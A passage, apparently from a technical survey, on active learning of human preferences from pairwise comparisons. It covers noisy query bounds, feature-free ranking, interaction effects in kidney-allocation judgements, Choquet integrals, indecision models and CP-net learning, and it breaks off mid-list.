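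Active choice is essential for an exact ranking. Jamieson and Nowak proved that a learner that picks pairs at random needs almost all of them. A closed region in three dimensions has at least four faces, so a random half of the pairs includes the pairs for all of them with probability at most about 1/16. For a 95% chance, the learner would need about 99% of the half million pairs. Getting most of the order right is much easier, for the same reason that random pairs were enough to predict further answers in the weighted model.

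### Searching with noisy answers

Jamieson and Nowak also gave a version that tolerates mistakes. *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications* (2011) reports that it needs on the order of d log² n queries under a particular noise model, or hundreds in the example above. In *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (2024), Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues object that this noise model makes errors unrelated to how similar two items are, which is unrealistic for subjective judgements.

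Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, let the chance of an error depend on the pair:

P(p over q) = 1/(1 + exp(−k·(u(p) − u(q)))).

With k = 1 for every pair, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If k is proportional to 1/‖p − q‖, the reliability of an answer depends only on how far w lies from the plane between the items. A third version makes k shrink exponentially as the items get further apart, which may be realistic if people struggle to compare very different things.

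The learner starts by assuming that w is equally likely to be anywhere in a box, and updates this distribution after each answer. Ideally, it would ask the query with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about w. Calculating this for every pair is slow, so Canal and colleagues proposed two shortcuts.

- **Equiprobable, maximum variance** looks for a pair that the learner expects to split 50:50. Among such pairs, it prefers one that tests w along the direction in which the learner is least certain.
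- **Mean-cut, maximum variance** looks for a plane that passes through the current average estimate of w, again testing the least certain direction. It needs only the mean and covariance of the distribution, and about d² operations per pair.

The variance matters because the predicted answer to a pair can be close to 50/50 for two reasons. The estimate of w may be too uncertain to place it on one side of the plane, or w may be known to lie close to the plane, where the answer is mostly noise. Asking yields much information only in the first case. For both rules, Canal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the information gain that rises with the variance in the direction tested.

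Their main guarantee covers the equiprobable rule. Let ε be the target for the geometric mean of the variances of w along the main axes of the distribution. The expected number of queries is at most of order

d·log(1/ε) + d²·log(1/ε)/(ε·k_min²),

where k_min is a lower limit on how quickly answers become reliable as w moves away from the plane. No scheme can do better than order d·log(1/ε), so the rule is close to optimal when noise is low.

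In four dimensions with ε = 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1 along each axis), the first term is about 18, ignoring constants. If k_min is 20, a person whose ideal is 0.1 from the plane answers correctly 88% of the time, and the second term is also about 18. If k_min is 1, the same person answers correctly 52.5% of the time, and the second term is about 7,400. Because ε is a variance, the factor 1/ε is the inverse square of the error, the same dependence found in the search for weights under Bradley–Terry noise.

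The geometric mean can also meet the target while the distribution remains wide in one direction, if it is very thin in the other three. Both rules counter this by always favoring the widest direction, but the theorem does not bound the ordinary squared error.

Canal and colleagues tested the rules on a low-dimensional map of foods that they built from the Yummly Food-10k dataset. They simulated people with random ideal points and ran 50 trials of 40 queries for each method. One set of trials used four dimensions and the same logistic noise that the learner assumed. Another used seven dimensions and Gaussian noise, while the learner still assumed logistic noise of a different strength. In both, they measured the error in w and how well the estimate ranked random batches of 15 foods. The two shortcuts did about as well as full information gain, and clearly better than random queries and two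 earlier active methods, one of them adapted from Jamieson and Nowak's. The mismatched trials suggest that the exact shape of the noise isn't critical. But every simulated person had an ideal point, so the experiments don't test whether real diners do.

Placing the foods on the map before the search begins is extra work that is easy to overlook. In *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features*, Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser (2019) addressed the related task of finding one target item by asking which of two items is more similar to it. They proved that their search converges to the target when the learner knows the items' features. When the features are unknown, they combine the search with a method that estimates the items' positions from the comparisons.

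### Ranking without features

A learner can also work without a map, treating items as labels with no known features. An answer about two items then gives no information about a third, except by transitivity, as when preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. Every item must appear in at least one comparison, so the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the number of items, n.

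Real answers may even form cycles, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Ailon (2012), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, allows for this. Each pair has one fixed answer, so repeating a question doesn't help. The best ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest answers over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the learner must find one that contradicts at most 1 + ε times as many.

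Randomly chosen pairs are poorly suited to placing individual items accurately. A random sample of order n log n/μ² pairs gives a ranking with at most μn² more contradictions than the best one. For the average item to be within a few places of its proper position, μ has to shrink like 1/n, and the required sample then exceeds the total number of pairs.

Ailon's algorithm starts with QuickSort, a standard sorting method that repeatedly divides the items by comparing them with one chosen at random. QuickSort uses about n log n queries, and the number of answers its ranking contradicts is within a constant factor of the minimum. The algorithm then compares each item with a sample of others at increasing distances in the current ranking, and moves the item if doing so clearly reduces the contradictions in the sample. It splits the list and repeats the process on each part. It stops splitting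 a part that contains many contradictions, because even the best order of that part contradicts many answers, and the error from using a random sample is small by comparison.

The total number of queries is of order ε⁻⁶·n·log⁵ n, which is far below n²/2 only when n is very large. With 1,000 items, ε close to 1 and a hidden constant of 1, the formula gives about 16 million queries, more than thirty times the number of pairs. It drops below the number of pairs only at around a million items. Ailon's theorem establishes how the number of queries grows with n, but it offers no saving over comparing every pair in a list of ordinary length.

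If the answers follow a noise model, the learner can recover utilities as well as an order. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which each item has a positive weight and a person choosing from any set picks an item with probability proportional to its weight. For sets of two, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with utility equal to the logarithm of the weight. The learner has to predict the choice probabilities for every set to within ε.

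A learner can predict choices from the full list accurately and still be wrong about choices from a shorter list. Suppose three films have weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the learner estimates 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. Its predictions for the full list are nearly perfect. But if the first film is unavailable, it predicts a 75% chance that the second is chosen, when the true chance is 50%.

The algorithm first sorts the items roughly and groups those with similar weights. It estimates each item's weight relative to one representative of its group, then links the representatives so that a short chain of estimates connects any two that matter, because errors build up along long chains. Chierichetti and colleagues proved that order n log n/ε² comparisons are enough and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even one that asks people to choose from larger sets.

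They also proved that a non-adaptive learner, which fixes all its queries in advance, needs at least order n² log n/ε² queries. In the hard case, the items come in pairs of comparable weight, and each pair is much heavier than the one before. Only comparisons within a pair are informative, and a non-adaptive learner has no way to target them. For 1,000 items and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the adaptive learner needs around 700,000 answers and the non-adaptive learner about 700 million.

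Such gains do not always appear in practice. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared a feature-free active ranking method with counting wins in random pairs. On two datasets, with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons, the two methods were almost equally accurate. The active method was so conservative that it left many pairs unresolved, and it was harder to run in parallel.

### Ordering items not yet seen

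Bergström and colleagues studied how much features help when new items arrive, using Bradley–Terry noise and a score that is linear in known features. Their approach also covers the ideal-point model if ‖x‖² is one of the features.

Their selection rule, GURO (greedy uncertainty reduction for ordering), asks about the pair with the largest value of

P(1 − P) × s,

where P is the predicted probability that the first item wins and s is the standard error of the estimated gap between them. The product approximates the learner's uncertainty about P. The factor P(1 − P) is largest for near-ties, so GURO will spend queries on close pairs if it is still unsure of them. Those are the pairs that a ranking is most likely to get wrong. Bergström and colleagues derived the rule from an upper bound on the share of pairs in the wrong order, but whether it is the best possible rule remains open.

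Bergström and colleagues first simulated comparisons of 200 chest X-rays by apparent age, with 35 features per image. BALD, a rule based on information gain, improved as fast as GURO at the start and then levelled off. They think BALD levelled off because it avoids pairs with noisy answers. In a second test, the methods learned from the younger half of 300 patients and then ordered the older half. All the methods did worse on the older patients, but GURO and its Bayesian variant lost the least accuracy.

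They then used human judgements of distortion in 100 images, negativity in 935 political advertisements and age in 6,072 photographs of faces. On the advertisements and faces, models that relied on features alone improved quickly and then stopped, because the features didn't capture everything people were judging. TrueSkill, a rating system that ignores features, improved much more slowly but didn't stop. A hybrid model adds a correction for each item to its feature-based score, with a penalty that keeps the corrections small. It improved as quickly as the feature-based models and continued to improve after they had stopped.

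In the clearest test of unseen items, Bergström and colleagues started with 3,000 of the faces and added the other 3,072 after 10,000 comparisons. The feature-based model's error hardly rose, while TrueSkill's rose sharply because it had no information about the new faces. The hybrid's error rose moderately, since it could place the new faces by their features but had not yet learned their corrections. The new faces came from the same collection as the old ones, so this was an easier test than the X-rays.

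In the tests with human judgements, the methods could choose only from comparisons that people had already made, so different rules often selected similar pairs. These tests therefore probably understate the differences between the rules. On the 100 distorted images, where the features captured most of what mattered, the choice of rule made only a modest difference.

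## Kidney allocation, where the weight of one feature depends on others

People deciding who should get a donated kidney sometimes give a feature more or less weight depending on the others. A weighted sum or an ideal-point utility can't represent this, because each feature has its own term and a change in one is worth the same whatever the others are.

### Interviews about kidney patients

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 American adults between January and July 2024. They recruited them from the general public through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, and asked each to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that designs the rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first discussed which features of a patient should count. They then chose between two patients in each of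 three comparisons and explained their reasons.

Each description of a patient listed six features: the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and past serious crimes. The first comparison set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where volunteers had often changed their answers to these comparisons. The interviewees also disagreed with each other on these two. Of the 20, 14 chose the first patient in one and 12 chose the first patient in the other.

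Two participants argued that a patient's child dependents matter only if the children are young, or if the patient is young, which suggests that the children are too. For these participants, dependents have no weight when the patient is old and a positive weight when the patient is young. No additive utility function can represent this preference, even after rescaling.

Other departures from a weighted sum were milder. Three people cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Some participants counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Half of the participants used a threshold or another nonlinear transformation of a feature. A learner can handle these cases by using a curve or a step for that feature, and the utility stays additive.

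One participant reported putting more weight on waiting time in the third comparison than in the second, because the patients in the third were closer on everything else. This remark is harder to classify, because fixed weights could also explain it. Waiting time settles more choices when the other differences are small. But if the weight really did depend on who the other patient was, no utility function could describe this participant, because a utility function scores each patient separately.

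Twenty interviews are enough to show that some people reason in these ways, but too few to estimate how common it is. Participants also tended to mix up their own reasoning with the policy they would recommend. Many thought that adding up weighted features described their reasoning best, although they couldn't give precise weights. The six features did not include the age of the patient or of the dependents, so a learner that included every product of the six would still miss the interaction that the two participants described, except to the extent that expected years of life was a proxy for age.

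### Kagan's objection to adding up moral weights

Philosophers questioned additive moral weights long before anyone tried to learn them. *The Significance of Value Additivity* traces the doubt to G. E. Moore, who in 1903 described wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. For example, a knife and fork are very useful together but of limited use alone.

*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) questions a common way of arguing in ethics. To find out whether a factor matters morally, a philosopher describes two cases that differ only in that factor and asks whether one seems worse. If they seem equally bad, the philosopher concludes that the factor never matters. This conclusion follows only if the factor contributes the same amount in every case. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, for instance, but see little difference between killing an attacker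 in self-defence and letting the attacker die. Someone who considered only the self-defence cases would wrongly conclude that the distinction never matters.

A learner can make the same mistake if it varies the number of dependents only among old patients. It may estimate a weight of zero for dependents and then apply that weight to young patients.

A defender of additivity can reply that "having dependents while young" is a moral factor in its own right. A learner treats it as one by adding the product of the two features to φ, so what matters in practice is how many such products the learner needs.

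### Counting the weights

With d features, the full utility is

u(x) = w1x1 + … + wdxd + w12x1x2 + w13x1x3 + … + w123x1x2x3 + …

The formula has one weight for every group of features. If all the features are yes-or-no, it can represent any utility function, up to a constant. If x1 indicates that a patient has dependents and x2 that the patient is young, a person who counts dependents only for young patients has w1 = 0 and w12 > 0.

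The number of weights depends on the maximum group size. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 triples, which gives the totals in the table below. The last column is based on the noise-free binary search of Ge and colleagues, with a target error of 0.05 in the weights.

| Interactions allowed | Weights | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 54 |
| Pairs | 55 | 378 |
| Pairs and triples | 175 | 1,392 |
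| Any group | 1,023 | 9,198 |

Volunteers in the heart transplant study answered about 40 comparisons each, so even the second row requires too many for one person. The figures are also optimistic, because the search assumes that the learner can build any pair it needs and that no weight is negative, but the weight of an interaction can be negative.

Fewer queries are needed if few features interact. If only three of the 45 pairs do, the utility has 13 weights, and by the same formula a learner that knows which three pairs matter needs 72 queries. There are 14,190 ways to choose three pairs out of 45, so 14 more yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify them if each answer could rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Comparisons between patients may not be able to do that, so the total of 86 queries is a target that may not be achievable. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets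 Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) mentions an algorithm by Herin and colleagues that learns a small set of interactions from examples of preferences, without a preset limit on how many features can interact together.

### Generalized additive independence

A learner can also reduce the number of weights by assuming that features interact only within certain groups. Under generalized additive independence, the utility is a sum of one function for each group:

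u(x) = u1(features in group 1) + … + uk(features in group k)

The groups may overlap. The utility is additive if every group contains a single feature, and unrestricted if one group contains all of them. Suppose ten yes-or-no features fall into the groups {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {5, 6, 7}, {7, 8, 9} and {10}. The utility then has 26 weights (ten for single features, 12 for pairs and four for triples), compared with 1,023 for the unrestricted utility.

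Features with more levels need more weights. Two features with five levels each need eight weights if their effects are additive and 24 if they interact freely.

Gambles provide a test of whether the groups are right. Consider two ways of allocating a kidney by a coin toss:

- Heads, a young patient with dependents gets it. Tails, an old patient without dependents does.
- Heads, a young patient without dependents gets it. Tails, an old patient with dependents does.

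Both gambles give a 50% chance that the recipient is young and a 50% chance that the recipient has dependents. A person with an additive utility who values a gamble at its average utility must find them equally good. Someone who counts dependents only for young patients prefers the first. Generalized additive independence requires indifference between any two gambles that give the same probabilities within every group of features.

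The assumption helps only if the learner knows the groups. A designer might have guessed the relevant pair in the interviews, dependents and age, but a wrong grouping leaves out an interaction just as an additive model does.

### The Choquet integral

*Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* describes the Choquet integral as the most studied model of interacting criteria in its field. It gives a weight μ to every group of features, from 0 for the empty group to 1 for all of them, and adding a feature to a group never lowers its weight. To score an outcome, sort its feature values from lowest to highest, x(1) ≤ … ≤ x(d), and let A(i) be the group of features from the i-th in this order upwards. With x(0) = 0,

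C(x) = Σ (x(i) − x(i−1))·μ(A(i)).

Suppose one patient scores 0.8 for urgency and 0.2 for expected benefit, and another scores 0.5 for both. An average with equal weights gives each patient 0.5. If μ is 0.3 for each feature alone, the 0.2 that the first patient reaches on both features counts in full, and the remaining 0.6 of urgency is multiplied by 0.3, for a total of 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38. The second patient still scores 0.5, so this model favours balance. If μ is 0.8 for each feature alone, the first patient scores 0.68, and one strong feature can make up for a weak one.

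Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani, in *On the VC-Dimension of the Choquet Integral*, also give the formula in a form closer to a weighted sum:

C(x) = Σ m(T)·(the lowest value among the features in T),

where the sum runs over all groups T and the numbers m(T) are calculated from μ. Each interaction takes the lowest value in a group where the earlier formula took a product. For yes-or-no features the two are the same. The utility is linear in m, so each answer still cuts the space of possible weights with a plane. A k-additive model sets m(T) to zero for every group of more than k features. With ten features and k = 2, that leaves 55 numbers, the same as for products of pairs.

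The Choquet integral can represent someone who counts dependents only for young patients. It cannot represent the tenant who likes higher floors only if there is a lift, because increasing a feature never lowers the score. It also needs all features on a common scale, because it uses the lowest value in a group of features, and finding that value may mean comparing years of waiting with number of dependents. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) points out that if the learner has to find how each feature maps onto this scale as well as the weights, each answer constrains products of unknowns. The constraints are then no longer linear, and fitting the model becomes a difficult non-convex problem.

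Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani used the VC dimension to measure how flexible the model is. Suppose the model accepts patients whose score exceeds a threshold and rejects the others. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of patients that it can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. The two researchers proved that the VC dimension lies between 252 and 1,024 for ten features. For d features, the lower limit is the number of groups containing half of them, which grows almost as fast as 2^d, and the upper limit is 2^d. A k-additive model with small k has a VC dimension of at least the number of groups of k features. With ten features and k = 2, that number is 45.

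The proof of the lower limit uses the 252 possible patients who have exactly five of ten yes-or-no features. Any chosen n of them can be accepted by setting m to 1/n for each chosen patient's group of five features and to zero for every other group. Because no patient's features include all of another's, the chosen patients then score 1/n and the others score zero.

Although the theorem concerns accepting and rejecting, the same construction works for comparisons. We can divide the 252 patients into 126 pairs and set m to 1/126 for the winner's group in each pair, which makes any combination of winners possible. Even a learner that chooses its own questions therefore needs at least 126 noise-free answers to be sure of the outcome of all 126 comparisons. With an additive utility over the same ten features, every combination of winners is possible for at most ten comparisons.

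Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani caution that the VC dimension describes a worst case, and that many methods with a very high VC dimension predict well in practice when combined with a penalty on complexity. They suggest limiting k as one way to control flexibility.

### Pairs that reveal an interaction

Even when the interacting features are known, it may be impossible to build the ideal pairs of patients to compare. Let x1 be a patient's score for dependents and x2 a score for youth, both between 0 and 1, and let φ(x) = (x1, x2, x1x2).

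Each cut in Ge and colleagues' search needs two patients whose features differ by a particular vector (a, b, c), one of them at x = 0. The other patient must then be (a, b), whose product is ab, so the vector can be built only if c = ab. If the learner can choose any starting point (x1, x2), the difference between the products is

c = (x1 + a)(x2 + b) − x1x2 = x1b + x2a + ab.

With a = b = 0.5, c can now take any value from 0.25 to 0.75. But a comparison still can't isolate the interaction, which would require a vector (0, 0, c) with nonzero c. If a and b are both zero, the two patients are identical, so c is zero too.

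Ge and colleagues' bound on the number of queries relies on inverting φ, so it doesn't cover this case. The same problem affects every row of the table above except the first. It also arises with the Choquet integral, because two patients with the same features have the same lowest value in every group.

This does not mean that the interaction is hard to learn. The learner can measure the value of dependents twice, once among old patients and once among young ones, using a third feature as a yardstick. Let x3 be years on the waiting list, with 1 standing for ten years, and suppose that

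u(x) = 0.3·x2 + 0.5·x3 + 0.2·x1x2.

The learner compares a patient with dependents (x1 = 1) to one without who has waited longer by t. If both are old (x2 = 0), the utility gap is −0.5t, so the patient who has waited longer is always preferred and dependents are worth no waiting time. If both are young (x2 = 1), the gap is 0.2 − 0.5t, and a binary search on t converges to 0.4, or four years. The difference between the two exchange rates, 0.4 − 0, is the interaction weight divided by the waiting-time weight. Seven noise-free answers determine each rate to within about four weeks.

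The weight of an interaction among a larger group of k features is likewise found by adding and subtracting up to 2^k such measurements. Their errors can add up, so each search needs about k extra answers. Each additional answer in a search still halves its error, so the exponential saving remains when features interact. But each weight needs its own search, so the number of searches grows as shown in the table.

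The yardstick must be a feature that doesn't interact with any of the others and matters enough to offset them. If the yardstick is waiting time, and waiting time counts for more when a patient is young, the two exchange rates are in different units and the learner cannot simply subtract one from the other.

The interaction is the difference between two exchange rates, so noise in either rate adds to its error. If the learner splits a fixed number of answers evenly between two equally noisy rates, their difference has twice the standard error that one rate would have with all the answers. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a single rate therefore takes about four times as many answers.

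### When chosen questions lose their advantage

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) used simulations to test what happens when a learner fits an additive utility to someone whose preferences contain interactions, along with the effects of unstable preferences and noise. The learner asked up to 50 questions and fitted a linear utility. Keswani and colleagues then measured how many of 1,000 further comparisons this utility predicted correctly, averaged over 50 simulated people.

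They compared random questions with two active rules, each of which picked from 1,000 random pairs. One chose the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate, and the other, a Bayesian rule, chose the pair with the highest information gain. When the person had stable, noise-free, linear preferences, both rules beat random questions in every setting they tried.

Every method became less accurate as the number of interactions grew. After 30 comparisons, the active rules still did better than random questions when there were far fewer interactions than features, but not when there were many. The results were similar for people who decided by a short series of if-then rules. The Bayesian rule was slightly better than random questions when there were many features, and both active rules were about equal to random questions or worse when there were few. A wrong additive model therefore mostly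 removed the benefit of choosing questions actively, but seldom made active learning much worse than random questions.

Changes of preference could do more harm. In these simulations, the person's weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. In one version the person simplified the decision by keeping only the most important feature, and in another they switched to entirely new weights. With five features and an early simplification, the Bayesian rule overtook random questions again within about ten comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active rules did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the 50 comparisons. They had chosen their earlier questions to estimate the old weights, and they still used those answers to choose new questions. Both rules recovered well from a smaller change, in which the person went from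 ten features to four.

If the person's weights were fixed and a random disturbance affected each utility gap, the Bayesian rule kept its advantage even when the disturbance was large. If the weights themselves varied randomly from one question to the next, the advantage almost always disappeared. Real preferences may be unstable in both ways. Boerstler and colleagues found variation between sessions, and four of the 20 people in the interviews changed their minds while talking, two of them about whether dependents should count.

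Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers if preferences may still be forming. They also suggest including interactions between features by default, with a penalty that removes those the answers don't support. Their simulations test neither idea. Discounting early answers wastes them if the person was consistent, and including every pair raises the number of weights from 10 to 55. With 50 questions, it seems better to include a few interactions that people have mentioned in interviews than all of them.

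### Letting people say they cannot decide

People may also have no answer to give. One interviewee chose a patient with a dependent and ten years to gain over a patient with no dependents and 20 years to gain, then added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) searched the transcripts of these interviews for signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 participants, and eight participants showed signs on two or more of the three comparisons.

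In their model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight. They add up the evidence for A and the evidence for B separately, instead of combining everything into a single utility gap. The person is indifferent if the total evidence is too small, and conflicted if the total is large but the two sides are close.

Suppose that life years gained and waiting time each have a weight of 0.5. In one pair, patient A is better by 0.8 on life years and patient B is better by 0.7 on waiting time, so the evidence is 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B. In another pair, A is better by 0.1 on life years and the patients are otherwise equal, so the evidence is 0.05 for A and 0 for B. The utility gap is 0.05 in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same answers for both. In Flanigan and Si's model, with both thresholds set at 0.4, the first pair produces conflict and the second produces indifference.

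They simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose. The simulated people had additive utilities over five features, and the learner assumed that their answers followed the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When undecided, some people tossed a coin, some went by whichever feature mattered most to them among those that clearly favoured one option, and some chose the patient most like themselves.

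| What undecided people do | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are measured in utility, as a share of the available range. The average is over random decisions, and the worst case is the single decision where the learned weights do the most harm. The weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Forced answers therefore work fairly well if the learner only has to make good choices in typical cases, but not if it has to report how much a person cares about each feature, or if a rare mistake could deny someone a kidney.

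Flanigan and Si then let people report that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the sum of the errors in the five weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, and to 0.014 after 100. They also simulated people who were never undecided and whose answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the error was still 0.16 after 100 of these forced answers. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34. The results were almost the same whether people distinguished conflict from indifference or only reported that they could not decide. The idealised forced answers did better only when indecision was extremely common.

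An undecided answer can be more informative than a choice. It shows that the evidence for the two options is close, which limits the weights on two sides, whereas choosing A shows only that the evidence for A is stronger by an unknown amount.

The size of the gain depends on how accurately people report indecision. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say they cannot decide just to avoid the effort, and that the benefit may be smaller if the learner doesn't choose the questions. Their model also assumes that choices between A and B are noisy, but that a person reports indifference exactly when the total evidence is below the threshold. The total depends on the weights, so the learner can search for the point where indifference begins almost as if the answers were noise-free. This probably accounts for part of the improvement. The saving is a reason to try an "I cannot decide"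 button with real people, but the fourfold reduction may not carry over.

Comparisons of this kind cannot reveal some preferences, whether or not people can report indecision. Suppose that two kidneys are available at different times and a person mainly wants two patients to get one each. If asked only about the first kidney, this person has no reason to favour either patient, because the right answer depends on who gets the second. If one of the patients is a relative and the person also cares slightly about that, the answers reflect only that concern. Flanigan and Si proved that a learner can then fit every answer perfectly and still recommend giving both kidneys to the relative, which is close to the worst possible rule by the person's own priorities. The learner would have to ask about the two allocations together, since more questions about single kidneys would not help.

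## Conditional preference networks

The numerical models of kidney allocation give every interaction a weight. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records only which value of each feature a person prefers and which other features can change that preference. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues designed it in *CP-nets* (2004) for people who can judge simple options but cannot supply a utility function.

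### Preferences without numbers

A CP-net is a graph with a node for each feature. An arrow runs from one feature to another if the preference over the second depends on the value of the first, which makes the first a parent of the second. Each feature has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values. Each ranking compares only outcomes that agree on every other feature.

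A common example, which appears in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), is a person who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Suppose this person also prefers meat to fish.

| Feature | Parent's value | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | (no parent) | meat over fish |
| Wine | meat | red over white |
| Wine | fish | white over red |

These three entries are enough to rank all four dinners from best to worst: meat with red, meat with white, fish with white, fish with red. Meat beats fish whatever the wine, so meat with white beats fish with white, even though white is the wrong wine for meat and the right one for fish. Boutilier and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since nobody stated that the main course has priority.

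Most CP-nets leave some pairs unranked. Suppose the person also prefers cake to fruit for dessert, whatever the rest of the meal is. The network then doesn't determine whether meat, red wine and fruit beat fish, white wine and cake, because it doesn't record how much the main course matters compared with dessert. It does determine the best dinner, which the learner finds by working down the arrows and giving each feature its preferred value.

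A CP-net can also represent the preferences of the tenant who likes higher floors only if there is a lift. The lift is a parent of the floor, because without a lift the tenant prefers lower floors. But a CP-net cannot represent an interaction that changes only the strength of a preference. If having dependents always favours a patient, but counts twice as much when the patient is young, age is not a parent of dependents because it never changes the direction of the preference.

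*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) adds numerical utilities to the CP-net. The utility is a sum of one term per feature, and each term depends on that feature and its parents. This is a generalized additive utility whose groups come from the graph. For example, meat might add 3, the right wine 1 and cake 2. The first of the two unranked dinners then has a utility of 4 and the second has 3. If cake added 4 instead, the second dinner would win by 5 to 4, although the CP-net would be the same. The network does limit the numbers, however. If meat added only 0.5, fish with white wine would beat meat with white wine, which contradicts the first table entry. Such limits are linear in the trade-off weights, and *UCP-Networks* uses this in an interactive procedure for finding the weights.

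### Finding a parent by changing one feature

A swap query asks about two outcomes that differ in exactly one feature. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, argue that people find these easier to answer than other comparisons. Choosing between two laptops can be overwhelming if each has a good feature that the other lacks, but not if they differ in only one feature. The answers to all possible swap queries also determine the whole CP-net.

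Suppose the learner knows that the wine preference has at most one parent among the dinner's four other features, but doesn't know which, if any. In each query below, the person chooses between red and white wine with the rest of the dinner held fixed.

| Query | Main course | Soup | Dessert | Place | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meat | tomato | cake | indoors | red |
| 2 | fish | mushroom | fruit | outdoors | white |
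| 3 | meat | tomato | fruit | outdoors | red |
| 4 | meat | mushroom | fruit | outdoors | red |

The first answer gives one table entry, that red is better in at least this setting. The second answer is different, so the wine preference must have a parent, which could be any of the four features. Query 3 differs from query 2 only in the main course and the soup, and the choice changes, so the parent is one of those two. Query 4 differs from query 2 only in the main course, and the choice changes again, so the main course is the parent. The table for wine is now complete. With n features, this binary search takes about log2 n queries after the first two.

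### Asking about a whole network

Research on CP-nets distinguishes two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the person prefers one outcome to another. If every table is complete, this is an ordinary pairwise comparison. An equivalence query asks whether an entire network is correct. The person either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a pair of outcomes for which the network is wrong.

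Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, point out that a learner can obtain counterexamples without showing anyone a network. In their example, a household robot lays out an evening outfit based on what it has learned so far. If the owner changes one item before going out, the change is a counterexample. A learner that uses only equivalence queries therefore learns from its mistakes and doesn't choose any comparisons.

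Koriche and Zanuttini proved that this is not enough for acyclic CP-nets, in which no chain of arrows leads from a feature back to itself. Suppose there are 1,024 yes-or-no features and a person wants a red shirt only when ten particular features are all present. There are about 3 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. The learner proposes a network, and the person picks the least helpful counterexample:

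- If the network never predicts red, the person points to the case where every feature is present. All the candidate sets agree on that case, so the answer rules out none of them.
- If the network predicts red in some case, the person picks a version of that case with only 20 features present, and answers white. This rules out only the sets of ten that lie entirely within those 20, of which there are 184,756.

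The second reply is possible whenever the proposed network has fewer than about a million table entries. At that rate, the learner could need more than 10^18 proposals. In general, no polynomial number of equivalence queries is enough.

Adding membership queries solves the problem. The learner starts with an empty network, and each counterexample reveals either a missing table entry or a missing parent. If a parent is missing, a binary search over swaps identifies it. For a network with n features, r table entries and e arrows, Koriche and Zanuttini's method needs at most r + e + 1 equivalence queries and e·⌈log2 n⌉ membership queries. In their example, the preferred shirt colour depends on the jacket and the trousers, which gives six entries and two arrows. Even if those three features are among 1,000, the method needs at most nine equivalence queries and 20 membership queries.

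### How many swaps are enough

Alanazi and colleagues doubt that anyone using an online shop could check a whole network, so they studied membership queries alone. They considered acyclic networks with n features and at most k parents per feature, and allowed only swaps as queries. The formulas below are for yes-or-no features, complete tables and noise-free answers.

The VC dimension, here the largest number of swaps whose answers can come out in every combination, is at least the largest number of table entries that a network can have:

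M = (n − k)·2^k + 2^k − 1

To see where M comes from, list the features so that parents always come before their children. The first k features can have at most 0, 1, …, k − 1 parents, which gives 1 + 2 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 entries. Each of the other n − k features can have k parents and therefore 2^k entries. The learner can fill in every entry either way, so there are at least 2^M possible networks, and telling them apart takes at least M yes-or-no answers. (Koriche and Zanuttini had given a different lower bound on the VC dimension, which Alanazi and colleagues showed to be wrong unless k is much smaller than n.)

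The teaching dimension gives a stronger lower bound. It is the number of examples that a teacher who knows the network needs to rule out every alternative, for the hardest network in the family. No learner can guarantee success with fewer membership queries, because its own questions and answers must also rule out every alternative.

The networks without any arrows turn out to be hard to teach. To prove that wine has no parents, the teacher has to show the same preference under every combination of values of every k features that might have been its parents. Fortunately, one setting of the other features can cover many combinations at once. Let U be the smallest number of settings of the other n − 1 features such that any k of them take all 2^k combinations of values somewhere in the list. Alanazi and colleagues proved that

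n·U ≤ teaching dimension ≤ n·U + (n − k)k + k(k − 1)/2,

where the last two terms add up to the largest possible number of arrows.

Their learning strategy uses the same list of settings. For each feature:

1. Ask for the person's preference over that feature in each of the U settings.
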